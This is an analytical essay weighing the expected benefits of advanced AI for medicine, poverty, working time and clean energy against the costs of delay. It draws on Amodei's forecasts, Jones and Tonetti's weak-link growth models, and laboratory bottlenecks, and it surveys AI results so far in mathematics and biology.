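# Expected benefits of advanced AI for medicine, poverty, leisure and clean energy, and the costs of delay

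## What advanced AI is expected to do for people, and what delay means

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence expect it to bring cures for diseases, higher incomes in poor countries, shorter working hours, and cheap clean energy. Most of these hopes depend on advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most mental work. Some depend on superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

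Around 174,000 people die every day, about one person in ten lives in extreme poverty, and in much of the world a normal working year exceeds 2,000 hours. If advanced AI would reduce any of these numbers, each year of delay means more deaths, poverty or work than there would otherwise be. This alone doesn't settle whether to delay, because advanced AI also carries a catastrophe risk, which is the probability that launching it kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Slower or more careful work may lower that probability. The reduction in risk needed to justify a year of delay depends on how large the benefits are and how soon they would come.

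### The predictions

The most detailed version is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to do research in biology and neuroscience. His term is "powerful AI", and he sets a higher bar than the definition of advanced AI above. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. His predictions cover the five to ten years after it arrives.

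The central one is that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in those 5 to 10 years, because in his view more and better researchers could find the key discoveries at least ten times faster. From this he draws a list of what people might get:

- Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, though fast-evolving hospital strains could hold out.
- A fall of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases. Some rare, difficult cancers would remain.
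- Prevention of most genetic disease by screening embryos, and cures for most of it in living people with a safer successor to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.
- Prevention of Alzheimer's disease, perhaps by fairly simple means once researchers understand the cause. Damage already done may be very hard to reverse.
- Better treatment of diabetes, obesity, heart disease and autoimmune disease, most of which he thinks easier than cancer.
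- Control over one's own weight, appearance and reproduction.
- A doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years, which nobody could confirm within the decade in question.
- Cures for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, and relief from everyday troubles such as anxiety or poor focus.

Amodei says that he used no rigorous method for the medical list and that it will almost certainly prove wrong in its details. The trends he cites only loosely support two of the items. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and infers that human science alone would eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 87% in a hundred years, and reaching his figure of 95% would take nearly 150. On lifespan, he cites the near doubling of life expectancy in the 20th century, from about 40 years to about 75. But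 much of that gain came from keeping children alive, as he also says, and slowing the ageing of adults is a different problem.

Amodei is less confident about poverty, where corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatments get in the way. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. For incomes, he sets a goal of 20% economic growth a year in the developing world, with half coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. The fastest-growing East Asian economies managed about 10% in the late 20th century. Growth of 20% a year would raise output per person in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a year to China's present level in five to ten years. The figure for the United States is about $75,000. Amodei calls this a "dream scenario" and says that it will not happen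 by default. He also hopes for a second Green Revolution in farming and much cheaper ways of limiting climate change, but gives no figures for either.

He offers no numbers on work. He expects people to go on finding meaning in relationships and in activities that a machine could do better, much as amateurs do now. He worries more about income. For a while people would keep their jobs by doing the parts that AI does badly, but in the long run he thinks AI will become so cheap and so broadly capable that the current economic arrangement will no longer make sense. A universal basic income might be a small part of the answer. He does not promise leisure, and shorter hours would benefit people only if they still had enough to live on.

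Fortune (2026) quoted Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, in February predicting a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, with cures for major diseases and new materials that solve the energy crisis through fusion or solar power. He had earlier suggested on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI could cure all disease within about ten years (Griffin, 2025). At an event that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) described in June, he said that advanced AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster.

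Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, in a June 2025 essay quoted by the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). He also suggested that a decade's research could be done in a year or even a month. A year later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), were more restrained. They aimed to speed up science, productivity and growth, but gave no date for any cure. They also rejected the goal of automating everything, which they called unfulfilling and dangerous.

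All of these people have a product to sell, and Amodei himself says that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they talk up the benefits. His essay still deserves more weight than the interviews. He gives reasons that a biologist or an economist can check, unlike a one-line promise to cure all disease, and he says where he is unsure.

### Where things stand now

In 2026, 63.6 million people are expected to die, according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections. Heart disease and stroke are the leading causes of death. Non-infectious diseases, including these two, account for nearly two thirds of premature deaths, according to a *Lancet* study summarised by Scimex. Such shares are partly estimates because most deaths worldwide have no usable record of their cause, according to the WHO's *World health statistics 2026*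 (2026).

The daily death toll is an upper limit on the number of lives faster medical research could save, and a good part of those deaths could be prevented without new research. According to the *Lancet* study, tackling known risks, such as high body weight and high blood sugar, could prevent nearly half of all death and disability. In INED's *All countries*, a table that the French demographic institute compiles from UN data, 41.9 of every 1,000 babies in Africa die before their first birthday, compared with 3.2 in Europe and 25.9 worldwide. There are about 132.5 million births a year, so if every country had Europe's rate, about 3 million fewer infants would die annually, with medicine that already exists.

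Extreme poverty means living below the World Bank's international poverty line, which since June 2025 has been $3.00 a day in 2021 prices, adjusted for what money buys in each country. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people below it. The number was around 2.3 billion in 1990, and growth in East and South Asia accounted for most of the decline, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* page. That progress has nearly stopped. In its September update, the World Bank (2026) projected that the rate would fall only from 10.1% of humanity in 2024 to 9.8% in 2026, and if growth continues at the past decade's rates, both the rate and the number will be higher in 2030 than today. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) extends current national trends to 2050 and finds a rate of about 15%, or more than 600 million additional poor people.

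Without advanced AI, poverty may well grow, which strengthens the case for speed, but the causes of that poverty weaken it. Mahler found 43 countries that are not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10% by 2050. All but ten of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high corruption, and it is far from obvious how advanced AI would end a civil war.

Working time varies widely between countries. The average worker works roughly 1,350 hours a year in Germany, 1,800 in the United States and more than 2,000 in India. At eight hours a day, the gap between Germany and India is more than 80 working days a year.

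Energy-related emissions of carbon dioxide reached a record of nearly 38.4 billion tonnes in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil emissions will fall slightly this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The project attributes the fall to the growth of solar and wind power, but also to the conflict in Iran, which cut oil use and is no basis for a lasting decline. It estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Hassabis and Altman place their energy breakthroughs in the 2030s or later. Even if AI arrives on their schedule, it will come too late to help keep warming below 1.5°C, and only technologies already on sale could still make a difference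 to that limit. The IEA estimates that solar panels, wind turbines, nuclear plants, electric cars and heat pumps installed since 2019 avoided about 3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025.

### Which benefits need more capable AI

The argument from delay applies only to benefits that depend on AI still to come, not to those that would arrive even if nobody ever trained a better model. Current systems can already help someone make sense of a medical bill, learn a skill or start a small business, all examples that Altman and Pachocki give. The obstacles to such uses are access, price, electricity supply, habit and trust. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s, which changed households gradually and unevenly. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) discusses these obstacles for the 5.6 billion people in low- and middle-income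 countries.

Amodei's list mostly fails the test because it depends on systems that can do nearly everything a biologist does. He is explicit that he means AI that designs the experiments, directs the laboratory work and invents new methods, not AI as a tool for analysing data.

Many cases fall in between. If scientists used existing AI to find a drug that is now being tested in patients, a halt in AI training tomorrow would barely change its approval date, because the remaining years will be spent on testing. The boundary also shifts as models improve, and current models can now do some of what needed a future system when Amodei wrote in 2024.

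### Kinds of delay

Delay here means that advanced AI arrives later than it otherwise would. It can happen in several ways, and the losses differ between them.

Slower development is the mildest form of delay. Developers might spend more time testing each model, or have fewer chips to train it on. Existing products stay in use and keep improving, but everything that needs a later model is delayed. If developers work at half speed for four years, advanced AI arrives two years late.

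A pause is a deliberate stop of limited length, and its effects depend on what stops. Under a pause in training, nobody makes a more capable model, but hospitals, schools and firms can keep adopting existing ones. Such a pause delays only the benefits that need more capable AI. The delay may be shorter than the pause if researchers keep improving their methods during it, or longer if teams break up and money moves elsewhere.

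A pause in release works in almost the opposite way to a pause in training. The company has the new model but keeps it from the public. Patients and small businesses can't use it directly, and nobody outside the company learns how to work with it. The company can still use it for its own research and could share it with a few chosen laboratories, so some medical benefits might arrive nearly on time. But the same internal use can speed up the development of the next model. At OpenAI, for example, Altman and Pachocki expect that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. A pause in release therefore need not delay advanced AI at all, and it provides a different sort of safety from a pause in training.

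A permanent ban would give up the benefits of using advanced AI, but some of the advances on Amodei's list would still happen without it. He estimates that human scientists would make the same medical advances in 50 to 100 years. If he is right, a ban would delay those advances by decades. If human scientists need 100 years, nearly everyone now alive will die before they finish. If they need 50, many of today's children and young adults will live to benefit, but most older people will not.

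Some proponents of the technology also support some form of slowing. Altman and Pachocki promise faster growth, and in the same document they call for an international organisation that could coordinate action, including slowing the most advanced development "when needed", so that safety work can keep up.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a year's delay. Suppose new treatments would prevent 1 million deaths in their first year, 2 million in their second and so on up to 10 million in the tenth, and then stay at that level. If they start a year late, they prevent 1 million fewer deaths in each of those ten years, or 10 million fewer altogether. That equals a full year at the final level, even though the first year's benefits were small. The claim that each day of delay results in some 170,000 deaths rests on the same reasoning, and also assumes that AI would eventually prevent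 every death. The reasoning assumes that the extra year changes nothing else. If governments used that year to fix their system for approving drugs, the benefits would grow faster afterwards and the loss would shrink.

### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

All the evidence about these benefits is indirect, because it comes from the past or from weaker systems. Theories of research and growth can identify which steps more intelligence would speed up and which would limit overall progress, but not how fast the steps would go. Research results, such as a new proof or a promising molecule, show that AI can already do one of the steps, though they don't establish whether people will be healthier or pay less for electricity as a result.

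In medicine, the decisive evidence comes from tests in people. Developers test a new drug in three stages. Phase 1 mainly checks whether it is safe, Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit, and Phase 3 tests whether it works in large groups. A drug that has passed Phase 1 may still do nothing for the disease. The most trustworthy results come from randomised trials, which assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so that any later difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment. Economists run the same kind of experiment in villages, schools and small firms. These trials can measure what one AI tool did for one group of people over a year or two, but that falls far short of measuring how advanced AI would affect a country's growth.

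Working-time records show how much of past productivity gains people took as free time, and energy scenarios show what would follow from particular assumptions about technology and demand. Forecasts record what informed people believe and can later be checked against what happens. Researchers can count the effects of past delays to other technologies, but no earlier technology came with a serious chance of killing everyone. Decision models are the only tool that puts benefits and dangers on one scale, but they require the risk of catastrophe as an input, and nobody knows how to measure it.

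## Would more intelligence speed up research and growth?

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 years depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster more or better thinking gets a task done. The returns are high for proving a theorem, which takes little besides thought, and close to zero for growing a tree, which is mostly waiting. Medical research and the economy both include both kinds of task. People who forecast slow change and people who forecast explosive change mostly agree on this, but they disagree about how much of the waiting AI could eliminate.

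### The case for tenfold faster biology

Amodei estimates that a tiny number of major discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most of them are tools, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes, CRISPR, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Each tool speeds up thousands of later projects, so finding such tools faster would also speed up most of the rest of medicine.

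He argues that a lack of talent holds these discoveries back. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, which bacteria use as an immune defence, but it took another 25 years for anyone to turn it into a general gene editor. Other ideas were delayed because the scientific community didn't support them. The successful projects were often cheap afterthoughts, so money doesn't explain their success.

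If each discovery depended on the one before, extra researchers would just have to wait. Amodei thinks that most discoveries are independent and that hundreds are waiting to be made, so many teams could work on them at once. He concludes that AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in ten, which is the same average rate, because the longer period leaves room for the unavoidable waiting at the start.

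The evidence for all this is a handful of cases and one former biologist's experience. Repeat success might show skill, but it could also happen because an early success brings money, staff and equipment. Researchers spent part of CRISPR's 25 years doing experiments to find out what the sequences did for bacteria. Hindsight is also a problem, because for every neglected idea that turned out to be right, there were presumably others that deserved neglect, and an AI would have to tell them apart or test them all. The CRISPR case still supports the weaker claim that some discoveries are delayed until someone connects facts already in print, and an AI that has read everything should be good at that.

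### What slows a laboratory down

Amodei accepts several limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to be done one after another. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict. Laws, habits and governments also slow progress, and nobody can get around the laws of physics. He expects AI to get around many of the other limits over time, for example by finding tests on cells that replace tests on animals. Intelligence would therefore speed up progress least in the first years.

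He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people expect because factors other than intelligence will limit progress. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one participant objected that he gives no reason for progress to stop at the level of the best humans. Noahpinion, an economics blog, quotes the opposite conjecture, that intelligence has a ceiling, like the roundness of a ball rather than the height of a tower. This dispute matters less for medicine than it might seem, because a superhuman scientist could choose better experiments than a brilliant human and so need fewer of them, but each experiment would still take as long as the biological processes it studies.

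Niko McCarty gives the most detailed reply from biology in *Levers for Biological Progress*, an essay for Asimov Press. McCarty likes Amodei's vision but thinks many of today's obstacles are in the laboratory and that a better computer program wouldn't remove them. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into a cell, which nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. The bacterium *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes at best, and human cells divide about once a day.

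Materials are expensive too. The price of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. The price of writing DNA has fallen much less, from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents now, and it stopped falling around 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters of DNA, which cost about $300. An AI could design a million such proteins in an afternoon, but the DNA to make them would cost $300 million.

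McCarty also complains that biologists know too little. They usually can't say whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* until they try it. Nobody knows what hundreds of *E. coli*'s own genes do, even though it is the most studied microbe. When scientists deleted the gene for an important signalling protein in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the others seemed entirely normal. Many researchers hope to build a "virtual cell", a simulation good enough to replace much laboratory work, but they would first need far better measurements of real cells.

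Even routine work goes wrong in ways that make it hard to automate. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling one of its projects. A robot doing the same work would have to notice an oily film that should not be there.

These objections are stronger against a fast start than against Amodei's ten-year total. His AI would also invent better methods, and McCarty lists some that look achievable. One salt-marsh bacterium doubles in 9.4 minutes, and microbes that grow twice as fast as *E. coli* could shorten many experiments by a day or two. DNA could also become much cheaper again. But somebody has to develop these methods before they can speed up other research, and faster-growing microbes wouldn't help with Alzheimer's disease, which develops over decades.

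### Weak links

Economists call a step a weak link if it limits the speed or output of a whole process because nobody can speed it up or replace it. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because the cold had made a rubber seal brittle. The shuttle would have been lost even if every other part had been perfect.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses this idea to explain why AI might change the economy slowly. He points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change that long-run rate. Jones raises the possibility that inventions of that size are needed to keep growth from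 falling and that AI is only the next one, but he also thinks growth could well accelerate.

He worked out the theory with his colleague Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a long list of tasks, all of which are essential. They ask how much total output would rise if machines did some of these tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, while everything else stayed the same. The answer depends on two numbers. The first, s, is the share of total output that now goes to pay for those tasks. The second, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all, as with left and right shoes. The formula is:

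new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The formula follows from how tasks are added up. The amount of each task is raised to the power (σ−1)/σ and weighted by importance, and the results are summed. When σ is below 1, that power is negative, so a task in infinite supply adds zero to the sum. Only the other tasks still contribute, so the sum falls to a fraction 1−s of its old value. Converting this smaller sum back into output gives the formula.

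If σ is exactly 0.5, the gain is simply 1/(1−s). The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Share of output made free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly, all software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.43 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Free and unlimited software would therefore make the United States about 1% or 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti also try a bolder case, in which AI takes over every task a remote worker could do on a computer. They assume that half of all pay, or a third of GDP, goes to such work. Output then rises by about 19% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if it is 0.5. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, gives the 19% figure for AI taking over half of all economic inputs, but the formula gives 35%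 for that share with the same σ.

The choice of σ matters a lot. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Economists who study how firms trade workers against machines mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and in this model those values are upper limits for σ. The history of computers also suggests that σ is below 1. When something essential gets much cheaper, people buy more of it but spend a smaller share of their income on it. Computers' share of business income peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and is about 3% now, although chips have kept improving enormously.

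The formula gives a low estimate of the eventual gain because it holds the rest of the economy fixed. Programmers and accountants who lost their jobs would move into other work, including some of the weak links. Firms would invest more, and free software might help someone invent a better battery. Jones and Tonetti account for these effects in their simulations.

The formula can be used to estimate how much of research AI would have to do for Amodei's forecast to hold, though it wasn't designed for that. Suppose research is a list of essential tasks. To speed it up tenfold, AI would have to make 90% of the work free if σ is 0.5, and 99.5% if σ is 0.3. Technicians, mice and DNA at 10 cents a letter would have to fit within the small remainder. The forecast therefore requires an AI that does nearly everything in the laboratory, which is what Amodei describes. If AI only did the thinking, and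 thinking made up two thirds of the cost of research, research would speed up at most threefold with σ at 0.5.

### How soon a new drug could arrive

The same reasoning applies to time. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a new drug takes 12 years from first idea to approval, with 5 for discovery and 7 for testing and review. If AI made discovery instant, the process would still take 7 years, so it would be only 1.7 times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper about parallel processors. *AI's Most Important Number Has Never Been Measured* states that if a fraction f of the work can't go faster, the total speed-up can never exceed 1/f. This is the same formula as for σ = 0.5, with time in place of money.

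Amodei replies that testing is slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average new cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so developers need huge trials to show that the benefit is real. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. For the drugs he has in mind, he allows about one year from start to finish.

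Much of his forecast depends on testing taking only one year, because he also says that researchers will need "a few tries". If testing took seven years, drugs designed on the first day would reach patients in year seven, within his window of 5 to 10 years, but drugs based on the results of those trials would not arrive until year 14. One year of testing would allow five to ten rounds within that window.

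COVID is also a favourable example because infections were so common that a trial could show within months whether a vaccine prevented them. Even if a treatment worked perfectly to prevent Alzheimer's in healthy 50-year-olds, a trial might take a decade or more to show it, unless researchers find an early sign in the blood or brain that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei sees the same problem with drugs against ageing and hopes for better ways to measure ageing.

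AI can increase the number of new drugs even if testing each one still takes seven years. If it finds ten times as many good candidates each year, ten times as many will pass testing each year, starting seven years later, provided there are enough patients, doctors and money to run the trials. The wait doesn't reduce the harm from delaying AI, but it changes who is harmed. Someone who would die in the third year after advanced AI arrives can't be saved by a drug that takes seven years to test, even if AI comes a year earlier. The delay instead harms people who would fall ill later.

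### Simulating the economy

Jones and Tonetti needed data on past automation for their simulations of the future, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in various American industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one over time. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. People do the remaining 19% and still receive more than half of all income, as one would expect if those tasks are weak links.

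Jones and Tonetti found that machines improve at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation comes from this difference. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". If the true rate was half that estimate, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

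The simulations then add a feedback loop. Research produces ideas that improve machines, and firms hand more tasks to the machines. Output rises, and part of it pays for more research. In one simulation, where AI continues the historical pattern, growth in the United States rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. The results for the next 75 years are nearly the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always have to do a few.

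In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, which only means that the equations have stopped describing anything real. Jones's later version, called "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the long-running trend in computer chips, has growth of 4.7% at the start, 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. By 2040, average income would be about three times what the old trend would give.

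The simulated change begins in 2020, but the real economy did not start growing at 4.7% that year. The simulation is better read as showing that growth reaches 13% about twenty years after machines everywhere begin to improve at the computer industry's pace. If that begins in 2027, growth would reach 13% in about 2047.

The long-run results are also fragile, because a modest change in σ, well within the range of published estimates, is enough to decide whether growth explodes. In Jones and Tonetti's approximate test, growth explodes if a ratio is above 1. The numerator is the yearly improvement of workers (0.5%) plus 1/(1−σ) times the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. The denominator is the economy's growth rate (3%, including population growth). With the historical automation rate of 1.7%, the ratio is just under 1, and growth rises towards 19% a year over a very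 long time. With the computer industry's 4%, the ratio is about 2. An earlier version of the paper used σ = 0.5, which raises the ratio in the historical case to about 1.3, and in that version growth did explode, though only after 2100. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, describes that result as explosive growth with a 75-year delay.

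The next few decades are less sensitive to σ. Incomes in 2060 were 19% above trend in the earlier version and are 13% above it in the newer one. Which history is used as a guide matters more, and the loss from delay depends heavily on it. In the slow case, the gain over the old trend grows by about half a percentage point a year between 2040 and 2060, so starting the whole acceleration a year late would lower incomes in that period by about half a percent. In the Moore's Law case, a year's delay would lower incomes in 2040 by roughly a tenth.

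GDP growth is a poor measure of gains in health, because GDP counts a cure at what people pay for it. A cheap pill that prevented most heart attacks might barely show up. Conversable Economist suggests that several more decades of healthy life could matter more to people than anything AI does for growth. Medicine could advance rapidly while growth stays slow, if the weak links in medicine turn out to be easier to remove than those in house-building or child care.

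### Why some people expect much faster growth

Some economists think even the slow simulation is too optimistic for the near term. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points.

By contrast, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger accepts much of Jones's theory but disputes the dates. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably keep doing for several decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class or looking after a confused patient at night. The blogger expects AI to beat people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, because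 robots will be able to do general physical work by then. Human labour would then no longer be the weak link, σ would stop mattering, and something else, such as energy, would limit growth.

The two positions assume very different automation rates. At 1.7% a year, firms would need about 40 years to automate half of the tasks that people still do, and at 4%, the computer industry's rate, they would need 17. Both rates rise later in the simulations. The blogger expects nearly all the tasks that matter to be automated within about five years. Jones's equations would presumably also produce explosive growth under that assumption. The blogger thinks so but does not report trying it.

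In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey objects to the equations themselves. The model assumes that new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but firms would aim their research at the weak links because that would be most profitable. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research specifically. Coey suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows as fast as companies can buy chips, which would relieve the shortage of slowly improving human labour that causes most of the drag. He admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. *GATE* (2025), which has an online simulator, is one attempt at such a model, and links progress in computing power and algorithms to automation and economic growth.

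The two camps disagree mainly about how soon machines will automate physical work and research. The critics have a good case on research. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they contain almost nothing about AI that writes software or proves theorems. Jones's essay gives choosing a hypothesis to test as an example of work that still requires people, but advanced AI could, by definition, do that too.

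The critics' evidence is weaker on physical work. In tests by the evaluator METR, AI can complete increasingly long mental tasks, and Bayesian Investor extends this trend to robots. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after some raced across the desert in 2005. Robots may well learn faster now, because what they learn at one task carries over to others. But even if a robot can rewire a house in 2030, robots will not rewire many houses until factories have built millions of them, and those factories need steel, motors and building permits. Growth of 30% by 2040 requires nearly all of this to go well. The simulation in which growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 seems too slow, though, because it assumes that AI will automate work no faster than earlier machines did.

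### Harms may not have to wait

Balsinde's summary of the February talk suggests that weak links, by slowing growth, may give humanity time to deal with inequality and with the risk that AI poses to its existence. Jones, who has a separate model of how much to spend on reducing that risk, has since stressed that strengthening one link in a chain does little good, but breaking one can do enormous damage. An AI that is superhuman only at programming would add a percent or two to output by making software free, but someone malicious could use the same AI to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. His slides from May 2026 mention Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, in connection with this danger.

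If Jones is right, the case for delay is stronger than it seems from the size of the eventual benefits alone. Most of the loss from a year's delay would be felt decades from now, by people who will probably be richer than people today. Any protection gained during that year could matter as soon as the AI is released.

His argument is strongest for attacks that need only a computer, though even there defenders can use the same AI to find and fix security holes first. It is weaker for attacks that need physical work, because the obstacles McCarty describes would slow attackers down too. A terrorist making a new virus, for example, would have to buy DNA, grow cells and find out why experiments failed.

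## What AI has found so far in mathematics, biology and energy research

If physical work is the main limit on research, AI should have achieved the most in fields that need the least physical work, and so far it has. In mathematics, AI has helped to solve dozens of open problems within half a year. In biology, it has sped up several early steps of research. In energy research, it has produced good controllers for experimental machines and long lists of possible materials, few of which anyone has made.

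### Mathematics

Research in mathematics needs no physical experiments. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) reports that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers were solved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are spread out, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models. Most of AI's results did not come from finding counterexamples, which can take more patience than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

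The largest batch of results came from OpenAI, which gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October published 722 papers on 372 of them (9%). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. For 42%, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of a typical result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent between $1,000 and $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress, which is at most about a month of a professor's salary.

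A hit rate of 9% is excellent when a failure costs a few hundred dollars, but it would be ruinous if each failure were a large drug trial. Zitnik (2026) draws the same contrast between mathematics and biomedicine in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In mathematics, checking an answer takes almost no time or money, so AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question.

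None of this has yet helped anyone outside mathematics much. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that medical scanners use to build images. Taken literally, the improvement he quotes would save less than a trillionth of the work on a billion data points. He still expects uses to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas. There is a precedent in number theory, which had no serious practical use for centuries before it became the basis of internet encryption.

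Understanding new mathematics may now take longer than producing it. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, the number theorist Calegari (2026) says that the October papers contain some tremendous ideas but are "atrociously written", and that some are wrong. AI models could presumably explain and apply the results too, but the public would still benefit only later, through work in another field that requires its own experiments.

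### What AlphaFold predicts

The best-known success in biology is AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold compares the protein's amino acid sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The program uses many such clues to predict where the atoms are, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

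AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, easily won the main test of such systems, a blind competition on proteins whose shapes experimenters had found but not yet published. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (Mao and Yan, 2026) describes its accuracy as close to that of experiments. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

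AlphaFold can often replace an experiment, but only because DeepMind could train it on the results of well over 100,000 earlier experiments of the same kind, which biologists had collected in a public archive over five decades. Most other questions in biology have no such archive, which is why McCarty thinks the virtual cell will first need far better measurements.

AlphaFold 2's predictions also leave out a lot that matters for medicine. The model usually gives one shape for each protein, but many proteins move between several shapes, and some have long stretches with no fixed shape. It is also a poor guide to how a single mutation changes a protein's stability. A newer version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA or drug-like molecules, but knowing how a molecule fits a protein isn't enough to tell whether blocking that protein will make a patient better.

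### Designing antibiotics and proteins

AI is well suited to antibiotic discovery because researchers can inexpensively run a first test on a compound by adding it to a dish of bacteria and seeing whether they grow. In 2020, James Collins's group at MIT measured how about 2,300 compounds affected *E. coli*, trained a neural network on the results, and used it to rank thousands of existing drugs and drug candidates. One of the top-ranked compounds, which they named halicin, had started out as a possible diabetes drug. It cleared infections in mice, including one caused by a strain that resisted every antibiotic tested.

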